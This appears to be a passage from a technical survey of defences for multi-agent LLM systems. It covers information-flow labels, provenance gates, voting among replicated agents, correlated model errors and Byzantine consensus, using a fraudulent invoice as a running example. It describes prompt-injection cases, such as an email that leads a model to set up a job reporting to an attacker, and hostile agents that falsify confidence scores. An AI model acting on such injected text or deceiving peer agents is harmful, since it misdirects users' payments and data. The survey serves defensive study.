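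*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) found that labels kept inside the agents' own software worked within one trusted system but failed once they passed through a compromised relay. In the paper's design, the layer that runs the tools creates the labels and signs them with a key that no agent holds. It also keeps its own record of the untrusted data that has reached each agent, so a compromised agent gains nothing by presenting a valid label taken from a trusted value. Every tool call has to pass through this layer, which is difficult to arrange when different companies run the agents.

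Even an uncompromised interpreter can miss that a value depends on untrusted data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL labels values only in the branches it runs. If untrusted data causes the program to skip a step that would have changed a value, the unchanged value also depends on that data but keeps its trusted label. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that Multi-CaMeL, which extends the same interpreter, could therefore let such a value into a message.

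Garby and colleagues built a language for agents without this gap and used the proof checker Lean to verify a stronger guarantee called noninterference. Roughly, changing data with a forbidden label can't change the probabilities of what an observer sees, except by stopping the program from finishing. Programs can still remove a label with an explicit command. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without policies. Turning on CaMeL's policies halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes.

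Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies only to agents arranged in a tree. Agents that message each other as peers, share a memory or communicate through a queue would need further rules.

### Tracking labels with FIDES

CaMeL's records of origin are a form of information-flow control, an older method in which software labels data and carries the labels along as it processes the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When software combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

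{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Two policies use these labels. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data led to it. Data may leave the system only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The first policy is very restrictive when applied directly to an agent. Once a model has read an invoice, anything it writes may reflect the invoice, so the software has to label all the model's later output as untrusted and block every payment. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables that the planning model doesn't see. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can adapt to trusted results as they arrive.

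The planning model can also learn a little about hidden data by asking a quarantined model a question and restricting the answer to yes or no, such as whether invoice 118 is for $4,000. The supplier's text can make the answer wrong, but each answer carries at most one bit. A ten-digit account number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so conveying one would take at least 34 such answers. *L3M* (2026) similarly limits a sealed subagent's reply to one of three fixed words, which carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits.

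On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none against FIDES with them on. The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES with policies on completed 52.5%. Costa and colleagues explain that many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to block. A request to pay an invoice "according to its terms" would fail for the same reason.

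*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) carries labels across messages and delegations between agents, and holds back irreversible actions until software has checked the whole workflow. This can catch a harmful request that a planner has split into innocent-looking subtasks. Multi-CaMeL would carry out such a request because it treats the user's request as trusted. Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced average attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%. A language model assigns some of the labels, which may help explain the remaining failures, since the fixed rules applied afterwards can't correct a wrong label.

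A harness can also take away dangerous tools before an agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a machine-checked proof that covers only single agents following a fixed plan. If, by the time the agent first reads untrusted data, the harness has permanently removed every tool an injection could call, an injection that triggers single calls can't reveal anything to the attacker that the plan itself wouldn't. The proof covers information leaks, not payments. The restriction also blocks legitimate actions, such as paying an invoice after reading it.

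### Provenance gates

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, let the model read whatever it needs and check the sources just before it acts. Their gate is software outside the model. For an action *α*, it collects the set Π(*α*) of all sources that contributed, and compares it with the set *T* of sources the owner trusts. Apart from checks for incomplete records and unknown kinds of action, the rule is:

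allow *α* if Π(*α*) ⊆ *T*, or if the owner has approved exactly this action.

The gate counts all input the model has received during the session as a contributor, so the model can't remove an attacker's influence by rewording the attacker's text. The owner's approval covers a digest of the full action, works once and expires. It arrives through a separate device that the model can't write to.

Anything the agent stores also keeps a record of its source. Suppose the reading agent copies a false account number from an invoice into memory, and the payments agent uses it weeks later. Rajagopalan and Rao's memory digests would miss this, but the gate would detect that the number came from the supplier and ask the owner before paying.

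Simply telling the model where text came from is much weaker. In a small test, Maloyan and Namiot gave a model a stored note from an attacker's email, along with a security warning about outside content. When the owner asked it to set up the "health check" described in the email, the model created a scheduled job that reported to the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that their gate enforces its rule under seven assumptions, including that every relevant read and write passes through its checks. They have not yet measured how well the gate resists attacks or how often it interrupts legitimate work. For invoice 118, the gate would ask the user to approve the payment unless the supplier was on the trusted list, even if the amount and account were usual. CaMeL could pay a known account without asking, because the invoice never reached the model that planned the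 payment.

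## Does it help to have several agents agree?

A user who must approve every unfamiliar payment loses much of the benefit of delegating, so some designs get a second opinion from other agents instead. One approach is to run several copies of the orchestrator and have the payments agent act only when most of them issue the same order, so that no single copy can cause a payment. Another is to have several subagents judge any order that looks doubtful. Neither approach helps much if the agents all make the same mistake.

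### Running several copies of the orchestrator

In state machine replication, a standard method for reliable services, several computers run the same program on the same commands in the same order. The program is deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), so working copies give identical results. A receiver can outvote a faulty copy by counting matching results, without judging whether they make sense.

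Language-model agents don't behave this way, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Given the same request, one honest orchestrator may write "Pay $4,000 for invoice 118" and another "Please settle invoice 118 (USD 4,000.00)". A program that compares the two texts finds no match. *LogAct* (2026), which proposes a shared log for making agents reliable, points out a second difficulty. Each classical replica works on its own full copy of the data, but agents act on an outside world that they share, so five replicated payments agents would pay the supplier five times.

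The orchestrator copies should therefore only propose an action, and the vote should come before any action is carried out. Each copy's harness can reduce the copy's decision to the action, invoice, amount and account fields of a signed order, and sign them with its own key. The payments agent's harness checks the signatures, ignores any free-text explanation and counts the identical proposals. With five copies, it pays if at least three proposals match, so an attacker who steals one copy's key gains only one vote, and the authority cut rises from one to three. The user's request must reach each copy directly, or an intermediary could mislead them all.

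*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a voting design for business tasks, treats model errors as "incorrect but not adversarial", so it uses 2*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* wrong ones, instead of the 3*f* + 1 needed to tolerate *f* hostile ones. If everyone trusts a payments harness to count the votes, 2*f* + 1 copies of an agent could be enough even if *f* of them were hostile, because the other *f* + 1 form a majority. This works only if all the honest copies propose the same action. An invoice written to deceive them can make them propose different actions, and the resulting errors are adversarial even though every copy is honest.

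Voting on each field suits payments because a payment has few fields. Two good drafts of an email will almost never match, so one model has to supply the text, but the harness can still compare the recipient and the attachments.

If an orchestrator crashes halfway through a task, running the task again may produce a different decision and repeat a payment. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends logging every model output and tool response so that a replacement can replay the recorded choices. It also gives each tool call an idempotency key, which works like the one-time number in a signed order. A replacement that replays the log also repeats any mistake in it, so it doesn't provide an independent check on the original decisions.

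### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose each of five orchestrators has a 10% chance of believing the false invoice, and their errors are independent. The attacker needs at least three of them:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009

If five copies of an agent each have a 10% chance of error and err independently, a majority vote cuts the risk to about 0.9%. If they always err together, the risk stays at 10% despite the expense of running four more copies.

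Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that 5% of false invoices are convincing enough to fool every copy at once. On the rest, each copy errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%.

| How the five copies err | Chance that a majority accepts the false invoice |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.9% |
| Together in half of each copy's errors | 5.1% |
| Always together | 10% |

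In the middle row, even a thousand copies could not bring the risk below 5%, because voting can't catch the invoices that fool every copy. Copies that run the same model on the same invoice are probably closer to the bottom row than the top. A false invoice also steers the copies it fools toward the same account, whereas copies that err by chance might name different accounts and fail to form a majority.

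### Independently written programs fail together

Engineers encountered this problem in ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system takes the majority of the programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, without communicating. The researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs and found significantly more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. When supporters of the method objected, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect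 of the method, the independence of failures.

A repetition with coding agents shows that voting can still be useful when failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models from several developers, each writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original entry test of 200 cases. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake. When asked for the smallest circle around three points, they computed the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger.

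Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Voting did little to correct the shared geometric error. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical program with that error.

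### How often do different models make the same error?

Models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, so using them together does not give fully independent votes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

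Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *k* models vote and their errors have an average correlation *φ*, the effective number of votes is:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13). At the same correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above about 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

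A majority vote among these models barely beat the best single model on one dataset and did worse than it on two others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with 15 models answering legal questions.

| Questions | Models voting | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
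| Choosing an explanation, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best. Some of the errors in Kohli's data are also debatable, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. Still, when all nine models agreed on an MNLI item, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems.

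Average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that if every model is wrong on a share *β* of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can exceed an accuracy of 1 − *β*. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong together 5.2% of the time, about 2.5 times the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. That figure rests on only 17 problems.

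These studies measured ordinary errors, but models may differ more in how they respond to attacks. Chu recommends mixing model families because text that defeats one family may not work on another. In the shopping experiments described earlier, a false claim about stock misled some Gemini models in most scenarios but hardly ever misled Claude Opus 5. A second model that resists the trick can be very valuable, but only if its objection can affect the decision. Two Gemini models would often outvote Claude under majority rule, so for payments it is better to let any approver block the order.

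### CP-WBFT and its 85.7% claim

Some researchers have tried to improve on simple voting by giving more weight to agents that are more likely to be right. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CP-WBFT, in which every agent answers the same question and gives a confidence score. Each agent then adopts the answer of any neighbour with a higher score than its own. The system selects the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

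The simpler way to get the score is to have the model state its confidence between 0 and 1. The other way is to feed the model's internal activity while it writes the answer into a small classifier, which the researchers trained on questions with known answers. In tests, the classifier correctly predicted whether an answer was right in 84% to 95% of cases.

Zheng and colleagues report that the version with the classifier reached the right answer every time, even when six of seven agents were "Byzantine", a fault rate of 85.7%, far above the one-third limit for unsigned messages.

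The six faulty agents, however, ran an older Llama model, and the honest agent ran a newer one. For each task, the researchers picked ten questions that the stronger model could answer and the weaker one tended to get wrong. The weaker models answered as well as they could, and the system received their true confidence scores. The experiment shows that a confidence score can identify the better of two models on 20 selected questions, but it provides no evidence about six agents that lie. The version that prompts the models for their confidence did worse, reaching the right answer on 90% of the mathematics questions and 30% of the safety questions when all agents could communicate.

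The task also differs from the generals' problem. One question asked how many flowers are in a garden, given the number of yellow ones and the proportions of the other colours. Any competent agent can work this out alone, even if six others answer wrongly. But an agent that didn't receive an order directly can't work out whether the orchestrator sent the figure $4,000 or $40,000, so it depends on what others report. The one-third limit applies to that situation, however well the agent reasons.

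Agents can check whether the quantities and prices on invoice 118 add up to the total, and one careful agent may be enough to find an error, but they cannot calculate whether the supplier has really changed banks.

### What happens when an agent lies about its confidence

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) objects that CP-WBFT trusts the confidence scores agents report, which a real attacker would falsify. The paper tested CP-WBFT with hostile agents that gave a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0.

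Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores reported confidence. The designer first chooses *F*, the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent should have to withstand. The agents then repeat the following steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It uses its own model to score each answer it receives, along with its own answer.
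3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score below its own.
4. It shows its model the remaining answers and their scores, and the model keeps or revises its answer.

The network must also have enough links. Lee and colleagues require it to be (*F* + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Each agent can then discard *F* answers and still hear from someone, without the network splitting into isolated parts. If no reliable agent has more than *F* unreliable neighbours, every answer that an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee covers only scores, so an agent will still keep a false answer that the scoring model scores highly.

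The table gives the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds, in groups of seven where everyone could communicate. Except in the last row, each group also had two honest agents with a weaker model.

| Test and strong model | Hostile agents | With CP-WBFT | With SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
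| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The results leave little doubt that self-reported confidence is unsafe, since a single agent misreporting its confidence reduced the good agents' score to zero on AIME 2025. They are weaker evidence for SAC, because the only attack tested targeted the confidence score, which SAC doesn't use. A hostile agent that wrote a persuasive wrong solution would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SAC depends on the agents' ability to score answers, and that an overconfident agent may discard correct ones.

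In the last row, four of the seven agents were honest, and all four began with the right answer to every problem. A majority vote on the first answers would therefore have been right every time, but after six rounds of SAC the majority was right 93.3% of the time. SAC also needs *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds, or 91 in this case, while a vote without discussion needs seven. This is a reason to collect every approver's vote before any of them sees another's opinion.

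### DecentLLMs: separate judges and a median

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, by Yongrae Jo and Chanik Park, presents DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents answer questions and others judge the answers. Worker agents answer a question without communicating. Each evaluator agent then gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for faults such as invented facts and bad logic, and sends its scores to the other evaluators.

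The evaluators combine the scores with a geometric median. If *A*ₖ is the list of five scores that evaluator *k* gave an answer, the median is the point *z* with the smallest total distance to all the lists:

*s* = the *z* that minimises Σ‖*z* − *A*ₖ‖

The evaluators' scores are combined using the geometric median, and the answer with the highest combined score is selected. The geometric median stays near the honest scores as long as most evaluators are honest and roughly agree, whereas a single extreme evaluator could move an average a long way.

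On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park estimated that two rival schemes, in which agents vote on one leader's proposal, would get 64 and 50 right. They assumed, without running those schemes, that the leader would propose a mediocre answer just good enough to attract the votes it needed. In a separate example with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs still chose an honest worker's answer when six hostile evaluators were added, but not when seven were.

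The hostile worker in that example was easy to identify because hostile workers inserted advertisements and altered numbers at random. The honest evaluators were less reliable on ordinary errors, giving one wrong answer a combined score of 83.0 and one correct answer 55.6. The median protects against a dishonest minority but not against a mistake that most evaluators share. If most of them believe that the supplier has changed banks, the false order gets a high score.

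Jo and Park's paper describes a protocol and some experiments, and relies on known properties of the geometric median for the protocol's tolerance of hostile evaluators. Chu's survey credits them with proving that agents whose outputs vary at random need new verification methods, but the paper contains no such proof.

### Can language-model agents reach agreement at all?

Two experiments from 2026 tested an easier task, in which agents only had to agree on a number between 0 and 50. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) used two Qwen3 models from 2025. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a reason, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if all the honest agents ended on the same number and one of them had started with it.

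With no attackers, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one, and it fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Just telling the larger model that attackers might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most failures were stalls, in which the agents reached the limit of 50 rounds without stopping. When later runs included attackers, they also mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to agree on a bad result. For payments, a stall is safer than a bad agreement, but it lets one hostile agent block the supplier's money.

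In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a simple filter against hostile agents. With 15 honest agents and two hostile ones, far below the one-third limit, a small Llama model reached agreement in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the settings. When software removed the highest and lowest proposals before the model saw them, dropping as many from each end as there were attackers, agreement rose to 100%. Each figure comes from only ten runs. The attackers pushed toward the extremes, which the filter removes, but proposals within the honest range could evade it.

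Both experiments used small models, and current models would probably be better at agreeing on a number. The filter's success still supports having the harness count the votes.

Agreement on just any number is also the wrong goal for a payment, although it counted as success in the second experiment. If half the approvers propose $4,000 and half propose $40,000, paying $22,000 would be worse than paying nothing. The harness should count only identical proposals and pay nothing if too few match.

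### When several approvals are worth their cost

A second approval is useful to the extent that an attacker has to do something new to get it. Approvers can share three things that let an attacker who has one approval get the second without doing anything new.

| What the approvers share | How one attack wins every vote | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The same wording misleads every copy | Use another model family, or a check in code |
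| An input | Every approver believes the same false invoice | Have one approver use the supplier's details on file |
| A key or harness | One break-in produces every signature | Give each approver its own key in its own harness |

Separating the inputs probably matters most for invoice 118, because different models that read the same invoice may all accept a plausible change of bank. The approver that uses the details on file can be a few lines of code that refuse any new account. Persuasive wording has no effect on that code, so an attacker would have to alter the records.

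If each approver has a separate key, an attacker who has broken into one harness can't sign for the others, but misled approvers would still sign. Using separate models helps when a false claim fools one model family but not another. Measurements of correlated errors suggest that a third or fourth model adds much less than the second.

Each approver that can block an order will also refuse some good ones. If each independently rejects 5% of good orders, two approvers let through about 90% of them and five let through 77%. Each approver also adds model calls and delay. These drawbacks are easy to justify for a large payment to a new account, which the user may never recover. They are hard to justify for a small payment to a known account when the user's signed grant already fixes the amount, and harder still for opening an invoice. A harness can make this distinction in code by asking for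 a second approval only when the account is new or the amount exceeds a limit.
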